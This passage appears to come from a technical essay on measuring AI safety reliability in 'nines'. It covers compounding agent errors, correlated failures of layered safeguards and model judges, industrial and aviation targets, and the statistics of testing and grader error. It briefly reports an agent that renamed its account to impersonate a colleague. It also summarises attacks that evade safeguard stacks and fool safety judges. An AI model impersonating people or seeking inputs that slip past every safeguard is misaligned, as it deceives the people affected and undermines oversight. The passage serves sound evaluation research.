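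Other evidence also suggests that the risk per step isn't constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Earlier mistakes probably caused some of this drop, since the agents rarely recovered from their first error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own record already contained evidence against the mistake, and in most of those no agent acted on it.

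The formula also assumes that an agent never recovers from an error. An agent that repaired nine in ten of its errors would gain a nine. None of the attempted repairs in those 95 runs removed the error, but a sample of failed runs can't show how often repairs work. Recovery also helps less with safety failures than with ordinary mistakes, because some safety failures can't be undone. In an example from Wang et al., an agent that couldn't reach a colleague changed the name on its own account in a shared system to the colleague's name. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the name back. For actions like this, the chance of at least one failure is the right thing to calculate.

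### Safeguards in layers

A long task has fewer nines than its individual steps because one failed step is enough to fail the task, but layers of safeguards can add nines because a harmful response has to get past every layer. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful responses and their misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000, so two filters with two nines each provide four nines together. If they have the same weaknesses, they may miss the same 1%, and the second filter adds nothing. Independence matters more as the number of layers grows. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1. With ten independent techniques, the chance that all fail is one in ten billion.

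Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components at once. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which assigns a share β of each component's failures to a common cause and treats the rest as independent. If each of two filters misses a share *q* of harmful responses, both miss

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

With *q* = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.108%, almost eleven times the independent figure, so the second filter adds one nine instead of two. Further filters add little protection, because the common part β*q* remains. With ten layers that each fail 10% of the time, the same β gives a joint failure rate of about 1%, which is two nines instead of the ten that independent layers would give.

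Engineers have tended to assume values of β that are too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested values of 11% to 20% for different kinds of equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves, β rose from 5% to 12%. For two components that each fail 1% of the time, this change more than doubles the joint failure rate, from 0.059% to 0.128%.

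Safeguards built from language models may share a much larger fraction of their failures than valves do. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how several checks performed on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their failures were independent, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to a β of about 46% in the beta-factor model. Pairing one of the judges with a layer of fixed rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and the judge, about what independence predicts.

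This is a good reason to combine different kinds of safeguard, though the test somewhat favored the rules, because their developers had tuned or patched them on two of the three collections of actions. On the third, the rules missed 52.9%. Yang also found that a safeguard's individual score is a poor guide to what it adds to other safeguards. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through.

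A more general formula needs only the correlation ρ between the two filters' misses. As Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write it, two filters that examine the same input both miss with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

For two filters that each fail 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 gives a joint failure rate of 0.109%, nearly the same as a β of 10%. The correlation also depends on who sends the inputs. Yang's figures come from a fixed set of actions, but an attacker who knows the safeguards can look for inputs that all of them miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven safeguards and compared the results with an estimate based on each safeguard's separate failure rate. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through than estimated.

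Layers also add refusal errors, because any layer can block a harmless request. Two independent filters that each block 1% of harmless requests block 1.99% together. In the seven-layer stack, the estimated refusal error rate was 60%, and the measured rate was 83%.

### Targets in industry and aviation

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure is too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), one nine apart. Each level covers a range of failure rates, measured as the chance of failing when needed for functions needed no more than once a year, and as dangerous failures per hour for functions in more frequent or continuous use.

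| Level | Failure probability per demand | Nines | Dangerous failures per hour | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 to 2 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 5 to 6 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 2 to 3 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 6 to 7 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3 to 4 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 7 to 8 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 4 to 5 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 8 to 9 |

Engineers choose the safety integrity level (SIL) by comparing the risk without the safety function to the risk they can tolerate. If a tank would explode once in 10 years without a safety valve, and the tolerable rate is once in 20,000 years, the valve must cut the risk by a factor of 2,000. This requires 3.3 nines of reliability per demand, which falls within SIL 3.

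*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, compares the hourly rate for SIL 4 with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The gap is real, but one number is per hour and the other per decision. A camera that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every error were dangerous and independent of the others, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would require 12.6 nines per image. In practice, consecutive images are nearly identical, and a train could wait for several before braking, so a rate per obstacle would be more useful than either number.

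Civil aviation sets stricter limits for more severe failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sets limits on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major failure conditions, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones, which usually destroy the aircraft. The last figure goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a total limit of 10⁻⁷ for system failures. They then assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally, so each got 10⁻⁹. The standard is therefore nine nines per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition and seven nines for all of them together.

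The number comes with a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. The FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that standard, Yang's two model judges would count as one safeguard.

### Severity and exposure

The same budgeting works for an AI service. If people can tolerate *T* failures of some kind in a period with *N* trials, the required number of nines is

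*k* = log₁₀(*N* / *T*).

Severity determines *T* and exposure determines *N*. The example below uses invented tolerances for a service with a billion messages a day.

| Failure | Tolerable number | Nines per message |
|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | 10,000 a day | 5.0 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 10 a day | 8.0 |
| Useful help with a weapon of mass destruction | 1 in ten years | 12.6 |

The last requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because nearly all messages have nothing to do with weapons. If one message in 10 million asks for help with them, the service gets 100 such requests a day, or 365,000 in ten years. The required rate on those requests is then 5.6 nines, and their rarity provides the other seven. An independent filter with two nines would lower the requirement for the model itself to 3.6. Both reductions depend on assumptions, the first about how rare the requests are and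 the second about the filter's independence. If dangerous requests became ten times as common, the model would need another nine to keep the expected number of failures the same. Confirming even 5.6 nines by testing is much harder than calculating the requirement.

### Random wear and systematic faults

People who doubt that any of this applies to AI usually argue that hardware and software fail differently. Valves corrode and metal fatigues, so identical parts fail at different times and engineers can measure the rate. A software fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. IEC 61508 calls such failures systematic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes the established practice of requiring more rigorous development methods at higher SILs instead of relying on measured failure rates. The FAA does much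 the same for design errors and applies its numerical limits only to hazards that are "statistically controllable".

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the distinction between random and systematic failures very misleading. A program that fails on an input will fail on it again until someone removes the fault, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive, so users still see failures at random, and probabilities are the right way to describe them. Like Zhao, he ties the failure rate to a particular environment. The argument fits language models well, since their failures depend on random sampling as well as on which prompts happen to arrive. On this view, five nines is a meaningful claim about a fixed model and a stated distribution of requests.

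Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reply that the calculations assume the same probability of failure on every run, which is rarely true of software. A program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours before failing in 2020. They also object to treating a million copies that each run for an hour as equivalent to one copy that runs for a million hours. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

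How much of this applies to a language model depends on how people use it. Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant failure probability may be reasonable for a simple program with no memory of earlier runs. A model with fixed weights that starts each conversation afresh is close to that, at least while the mix of requests stays the same. An agent that keeps notes and changes files for weeks is much less like it. A new jailbreak that spreads online can affect every copy of a model at once, as 29 February affects every copy of a program with a leap-year bug. The failure rate for last month's traffic, even if correct, is then a poor guide to the next day's. This is consistent with Littlewood's view that testing in one environment can't currently predict reliability in another.

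The two sides differ more over what to do instead. Daniels and Tudor would rely on rigorous development and, where practicable, mathematical proof that software meets its requirements. They point out that no passenger aircraft had been lost because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software met its requirements, but the requirements were flawed. This approach is hard to apply to language models because nobody can write a complete specification of harmless conversation, and developers can't inspect a trained network line by line against one. Safety arguments for AI models therefore have to rely more on failure rates measured on a stated distribution than those for aircraft software do, even though the conditions for trusting these rates are harder to meet.

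## What a finite number of tests can show

A model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could have three nines of reliability or ten. The result only rules out failure rates high enough to make a run with no failures unlikely. To show one more nine of reliability, testers need ten times as many tests without a failure.

### Clean runs and the rule of three

If each test fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time solves

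(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A claim of five nines takes about 300,000 clean tests to support at 95% confidence, and about 460,000 at 99%, because the 3 becomes 4.6. A clean run of *n* tests supports log₁₀ *n* − 0.48 nines at 95% confidence.

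To pass such a test reliably, a model has to be much better than the target. A model with exactly five nines has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, a model needs a failure rate of about one in 2.8 million, or 6.5 nines. A tester can lower this requirement by allowing a few failures and running more tests. With up to three failures allowed in 775,000 tests, the 95% limit is still five nines, and a model with about 5.6 nines passes 90% of the time.

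The weapons example in the previous section required 5.6 nines on requests that arrive 100 times a day. Confirming that rate takes about 1.1 million tests without a failure, which is as many requests as the service would receive in 30 years. The developer would have to write or generate nearly all of these tests, and they might not resemble real requests.

The rule also assumes that the tester plans the run in advance and reports the result whatever it is. Suppose a developer tries ten slightly different versions of a model, each with exactly five nines, and runs 300,000 fresh tests on each. The chance that at least one version passes is 40%. Stopping a test as soon as the results look good causes a similar problem. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses limits that stay valid whenever the tester stops, though they are somewhat wider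 than those for a fixed number of tests.

### Exact limits and smoothed estimates

When testing produces failures, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limits extend the same reasoning. Given *K* failures in *N* tests, the upper 95% limit is the failure rate at which *K* or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which *K* or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Because the 5% is split between the two limits, the upper limit after *N* tests with no failures is about 3.7/*N* instead of 3/*N*.

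A common way to get a usable single estimate is Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces *K*/*N* with

(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1).

This is the average failure rate under a Bayesian analysis with a prior that gives more weight to very low and very high rates. The table applies both methods to 100,000 independent tests.

| Failures | Plain estimate (nines) | Smoothed estimate (nines) | Exact 95% limits (nines) |
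|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 5.3 | 4.4 to infinity |
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 to 6.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 to 5.2 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 to 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 to 3.1 |

Smoothing avoids infinite nines after a run with no failures, but the 5.3 nines in the first row come mostly from the added half. A uniform prior would give (*K* + 1)/(*N* + 2) instead, which is 5.0 nines for the same run. The choice of prior hardly matters when there are ten failures, but the upper limit is the figure to rely on when there are none.

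Many evaluations use neither method and instead report the normal approximation, *p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*N*), where *p̂* is the observed failure rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this interval has zero width when a model passes or fails every test. In their simulations, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation that is more accurate near 0 and 1. They consider the exact limits too wide, though some excess caution seems reasonable for a safety claim.

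Their title warns against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. For rare failures, even 10,000 can be too few. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, 37% of runs of that size will have no failures, and the interval will then shrink to zero and exclude the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. With one to three failures, its lower end is negative, even if the developer ran millions of tests.

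### Precision depends on the failures seen

The standard error of a failure rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Converting it to nines means dividing by *p* and by the natural logarithm of 10, which is about 2.30. When *p* is small, this gives

standard error in nines ≈ 0.43 / √*K*.

The number of tests has dropped out. Twenty failures in 2,000 tests and twenty failures in 2 million tests both fix the number of nines to within a standard error of about 0.1. Getting to that precision at five nines takes about 1.9 million tests, because failures are so scarce. (The formula is poor below about ten failures, where the exact limits are lopsided.)

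Comparing two models is harder still, since both estimates are uncertain. Suppose one model fails once in 10,000 responses and another once in 20,000, a difference of 0.30 nines. The developer wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That requires the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors wide:

0.30 = 2.8 × 0.43 × √(1/*K*₁ + 1/*K*₂).

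If one model fails once in 10,000 tests on average and another once in 20,000, telling them apart takes roughly 490,000 tests per model, in which the first would be expected to fail about 49 times and the second about 25. Telling failure rates of 10% and 5% apart takes only about 460 tests per model, while telling one in 100,000 from one in 200,000 takes 4.9 million.

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of tests needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question, which removes the noise from some questions being harder for both. In the example above, the comparison needs about a third as many tests in the best case, where the other model fails on every prompt that the safer model fails on. Using the same prompts doesn't reduce the number of tests if the two models fail on unrelated prompts.

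### A thousand prompts sampled ten times

All of this assumes independent tests, and ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts don't amount to 10,000 of them. The usual correction for reused prompts is the design effect,

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of samples per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. Dividing the number of responses by *D* gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative.

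Model B from the first section fails 10% of the time on one prompt in a thousand. Its ρ is about 0.1, because the correlation for a few equally bad prompts roughly equals their failure probability. With ten samples per prompt, the design effect is 1.9, so the 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 5,300 independent ones. If the bad prompts failed every time, ρ would be 1 and the 10,000 responses would be equivalent to only 1,000. A clean run would then put the upper limit at 0.3%. Applying the rule of three as if all 10,000 responses were independent would give 0.03%, overstating the demonstrated reliability by one nine.

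Nobody knows ρ in advance, but clustered standard errors estimate its effect from the data. The method adds a term for every pair of responses to the same prompt:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/*N*²) Σ (*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)(*yⱼ* − *ȳ*),

where *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, *ȳ* is the overall failure rate, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses that share a prompt. When failures bunch on the same prompts, the products are large and positive. Say that five of the 10,000 responses fail and all five belong to one prompt. The failure rate is 0.05%, and the ordinary standard error is 0.022 percentage points. The clustered one is 0.05 points, as large as the estimate itself, which makes sense because the tester has found only one bad prompt.

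*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, cites earlier work in which clustered standard errors were more than three times as large as the naive ones. A difference that large means the evaluation had less than a ninth of the information it appeared to have. But Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals also miss the true value too often when there is little data, and that with no failures they shrink to zero width, as ordinary intervals do. Prompts can form clusters too, as when a developer generates 1,000 prompts from 20 templates.

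### Many prompts or many samples per prompt

For a fixed number of responses, the most precise estimate of the average failure rate comes from using each prompt once. Repeats are worthwhile when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs *c* times as much as a response, the best number of samples per prompt is

*m* = √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ).

With *c* = 20, this is about 13 when ρ is 0.1 and between 4 and 5 when ρ is 0.5. Repeats also show how likely each prompt is to fail, which a tester needs to know to tell model A from model B.

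*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) argues for repeating each prompt more times. Its method is adapted from electronics, where engineers expose components to heat or vibration to make hidden faults appear sooner. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. A shallow test sampled three answers per prompt at temperature 0, the least random setting. A deep test sampled 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o mini graded the answers.

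In the shallow test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. In the deep test at temperature 0, with 9,000 responses per model, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. The comparison depended heavily on the definition of failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers that did not clearly refuse a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
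| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can substantially understate risk, which is clearly true for individual prompts. A prompt that fails 5% of the time passes all three of three independent samples 86% of the time, but passes all 100 of 100 samples less than 1% of the time. For every model, a smaller share of prompts had no observed failures in the deep test.

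Taking more samples from the same prompts at the same temperature makes an average less noisy but doesn't change its expected value. On the shallow test's scoring scale, which gives half credit for an unclear refusal, Gemma's deep-test grades average about 0.88. The gap between that and its shallow-test score of 0.978 is about six times the standard error expected from 270 responses. Something other than depth must explain most of the gap, perhaps a difference in how the two tests combined their scores.

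The deep test also has fewer independent observations than responses. If ρ were 0.5, 9,000 responses to 90 prompts would give about as much information as 180 independent ones, and ρ could well be higher at temperature 0, where a model tends to repeat itself. Broadwater found that estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, but more samples per prompt don't reduce the noise from having only 90 prompts. His margins of error for the comparison across temperatures do account for that noise, because he calculated them by resampling whole prompts. He also warns that intervals that assume independence may be too narrow.

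### A guarantee over a distribution of conversations

A fixed benchmark covers only the prompts it contains. If testers define a probability distribution over conversations and sample from it at random, the exact limits apply to the whole distribution, including conversations they never ran. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025, published at the ICLR 2026 conference) does this with a method called C3LLM.

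They started from 68 harmful goals in chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime. For each goal they built a pool of 100 related but less harmful questions, from which a computer could draw conversations of five questions. This allows about nine billion different sequences per goal. They used four rules for drawing them, including one that chooses the next question according to whether the model refused the last. For each goal and rule, they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether any answer gave away the harmful target, and calculated exact 95% limits on the chance that a random conversation fails. These are the median limits under the adaptive rule:

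| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1% to 33.7% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6% to 40.3% | 39.3% to 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2% to 48.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2% to 73.5% | 56.5% to 83.0% |

These results are strong for the weaker models. A lower limit of 54% leaves little doubt that DeepSeek-R1 could be led into harmful answers on a typical cybercrime goal. In 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and rule, the model's lower limit exceeded its failure rate on single questions by more than five percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is rough, and a conversation of five questions also has five chances to fail rather than one.

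The limits are much less informative about the safer models. Fifty conversations without a failure give an upper limit of 7.1% on the failure rate, or 1.15 nines, which is the best result any model can get with this sample size. Certifying five nines for one goal and one rule would take about 369,000 conversations without a failure, and certifying all 272 combinations would take about 100 million. Exact limits from plain sampling also typically give a lower limit of zero for aligned models, according to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), whose method steers the model towards harmful outputs to get a better lower limit.

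Each guarantee holds only for the chosen pool of questions, the rule for drawing them, the model version and the grader. It doesn't cover an attacker who asks different questions, and it isn't an estimate of how often ordinary conversations go wrong, since almost nobody draws questions from such a pool. Grader mistakes affect the limits. The 95% applies to each interval separately, so up to about 14 of a model's 272 intervals could be expected to miss the true value. The median of many limits summarizes typical results but has no 95% guarantee.

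### The 1993 argument against testing for very high reliability

Software engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so the first failure in a test of one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average to 114 years.

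Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% per input to 0.08% as programmers removed faults, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the rate. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target once programmers had removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

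Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards doesn't avoid this limit either, because testers would have to confirm that the safeguards fail independently. In one example, two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours, but the true figure is once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. For an AI service with two filters of three nines each, independence would imply six nines. To confirm that, testers would have to run about 3 million harmful responses through the filters and see none get past both.

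How far this applies to language models depends on the kind of trial. Butler and Finelli wrote about systems that process inputs ten times a second and that testers can't run much faster than real time. They calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Chat responses are closer to the second case because a developer can generate thousands at once. At the prices in Broadwater's example, which assumes short answers and a cheap grader, 300,000 graded responses cost about $25, and the 3 billion needed for nine nines would cost about $250,000.

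For short responses, the main obstacles are finding 3 billion independent prompts that represent real use and grading the answers with few enough mistakes, rather than paying for the tests. Testing agents is more like testing aircraft because each test takes much longer. If a task takes an hour, 300,000 tasks take 34 years of running time, or about 12 days on 1,000 copies, and each needs a realistic environment that earlier runs haven't altered.

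### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which combines a prior belief about the failure rate with the test results. They first considered an observer with no useful prior belief. After a time *t*₀ without failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive a further time *t* is

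*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. The formula for separate trials gives almost the same result. After 300,000 clean responses, the chance that the next 300,000 are also clean is about 50%, and the chance that the next million are all clean is about 23%.

Developers know how they trained a model and how earlier models behaved, and a Bayesian analysis lets them combine this prior knowledge with test results. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle, but show how much of the conclusion must come from the prior. In one of their examples, an observer concludes after 1,000 hours without failure that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test raises it by about four points.

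A good record with earlier products is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a development method has met its target in all of *n* previous projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, the next project still has a one-in-seven chance of missing its target. Even that assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. They expected that combining good process evidence with long testing would support only somewhat higher reliability claims than either alone.

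A later paper, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), covers the case where an expert can state only part of their belief about a system. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that a model has at least five nines, and has no view on how often it fails if that claim is false. In the worst case it would then always fail, so the probability of failure on the next response could be just over 1%, or about two nines.

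Even a modest number of tests helps a lot here, because a model that always fails would fail the first one. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the most damaging possibility left in the expert's 1% is a failure rate of around one in 1,000, since a model with that rate would have a fair chance of passing them all. The worst-case probability of failure on the next response falls to about 1.4 in 100,000, or nearly five nines. The rule of three would require 300 times as many tests to show five nines.

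But the whole gain depends on the expert's 99% confidence, which the test can barely check, because a model with only four nines would pass 1,000 tests 90% of the time. If that confidence came from the model's good behaviour on similar tests, the argument would also rely on the same evidence twice.

According to Daniels and Tudor, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while stating that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that told engineers never to assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, whatever the evidence. A plant that needed more than four nines therefore had to get the rest from separate safety mechanisms.

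## How errors by the grader distort low failure rates

The limits in the previous section assume that the grader can always tell a failure from a harmless response. When there are 300,000 responses to grade, the grader is usually a language model, and its mistakes matter more as failures become rarer.

Two numbers describe a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Its sensitivity *s* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is *p*, the grader flags a share

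*r* = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*).

A model with five nines of reliability produces 10 failures in a million responses. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses would flag 9 of those failures and about 1,000 harmless responses. The measured failure rate would be 0.1009%, so the model would appear to have about three nines, and 99% of the flags would be false.

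| True nines | Measured, if the grader misses half of failures and raises no false alarms | Measured, with 90% sensitivity and 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

A grader that misses half of all failures overstates reliability by 0.3 nines, whatever the true failure rate. False alarms set a floor under the measured failure rate, so with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a model that never failed would still score only three nines. Measuring five nines to within a tenth of a nine would require a false-alarm rate below about 2.6 in a million, even if the grader caught every failure.

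Missed failures seriously distort the measured failure rate only when the grader misses nearly all of them. A grader that caught only 1% of failures would add two nines that the model doesn't have. This can happen under attack, as Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge*, where adversarial changes to a model's output could make some safety judges classify every harmful response as safe.

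The same arithmetic affects measurements of real traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in method can significantly change such figures. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

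### How well model graders agree with people

Researchers often validate a grader by measuring its overall agreement with human labels on a small sample, which is weak evidence that it can measure low failure rates. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the main judge agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 items. The five errors amount to a rate of about 5%, high enough to obscure any failure rate below 1%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has a better design. It uses 600 human-labelled responses and reports separate rates of false alarms and misses for each model and type of harm. But even 600 harmless responses without a false alarm would only show that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.5%.

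Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight graders on identical outputs. One part of the study used 1,040 responses from an automated attack on two older Llama models, of which the first author labelled 48 harmful. The published counts of misses and extra flags give these error rates for four of the graders:

| Grader | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Nines for a model that never fails |
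|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 1.7 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 2.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 1.3 |

None of the four graders could measure three nines of reliability on responses like these. They might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic, and another annotator would have labelled some responses differently.

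*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. It attacked four open-weight models and collected human labels for 6,642 of the outputs that one judge flagged as harmful. The human labelers considered only 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. (The paper's text gives 22% as the harmless share, but its counts show that it is the harmful share.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better than chance.

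The title overstates the problem somewhat, because the sample leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The sample also can't show how many failures the first judge missed. But it is good evidence about the flagged outputs, which determine a low measured rate. Similarly, the judge in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals.

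False alarms also add up when an attack gets many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of a thousand harmless responses to the same request. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* samples up to 10,000 responses per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate as measured by the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people confirmed.

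### Definitions of harm and reversed rankings

Graders sometimes disagree because they define harm differently. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the request asked from whether the output could plausibly hurt anyone. A joke headline written in answer to a request for fake news does what was asked but couldn't plausibly hurt anyone. The human labels in the two studies also followed different standards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* allowed instructions that wouldn't work to count as harmful, whereas Wan's guideline required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news, though not for weapons or hacking.

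Few researchers state which question they mean. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing and found that 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the grader.

Even with the same judge and the same scores, the cutoff matters. When a judge scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. That is a difference of more than half a nine. The choice of grader could also reverse which model looked safer:

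| Attack success rate according to | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 failures, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that humans had labeled harmless, and 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation scores the response without the request, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can look dangerous. Its gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the HarmBench gap was not and could be chance.

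Grader errors change the ranking of models less when the models differ a lot. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword search with a model judge on 79 models. The two methods gave different success rates but ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

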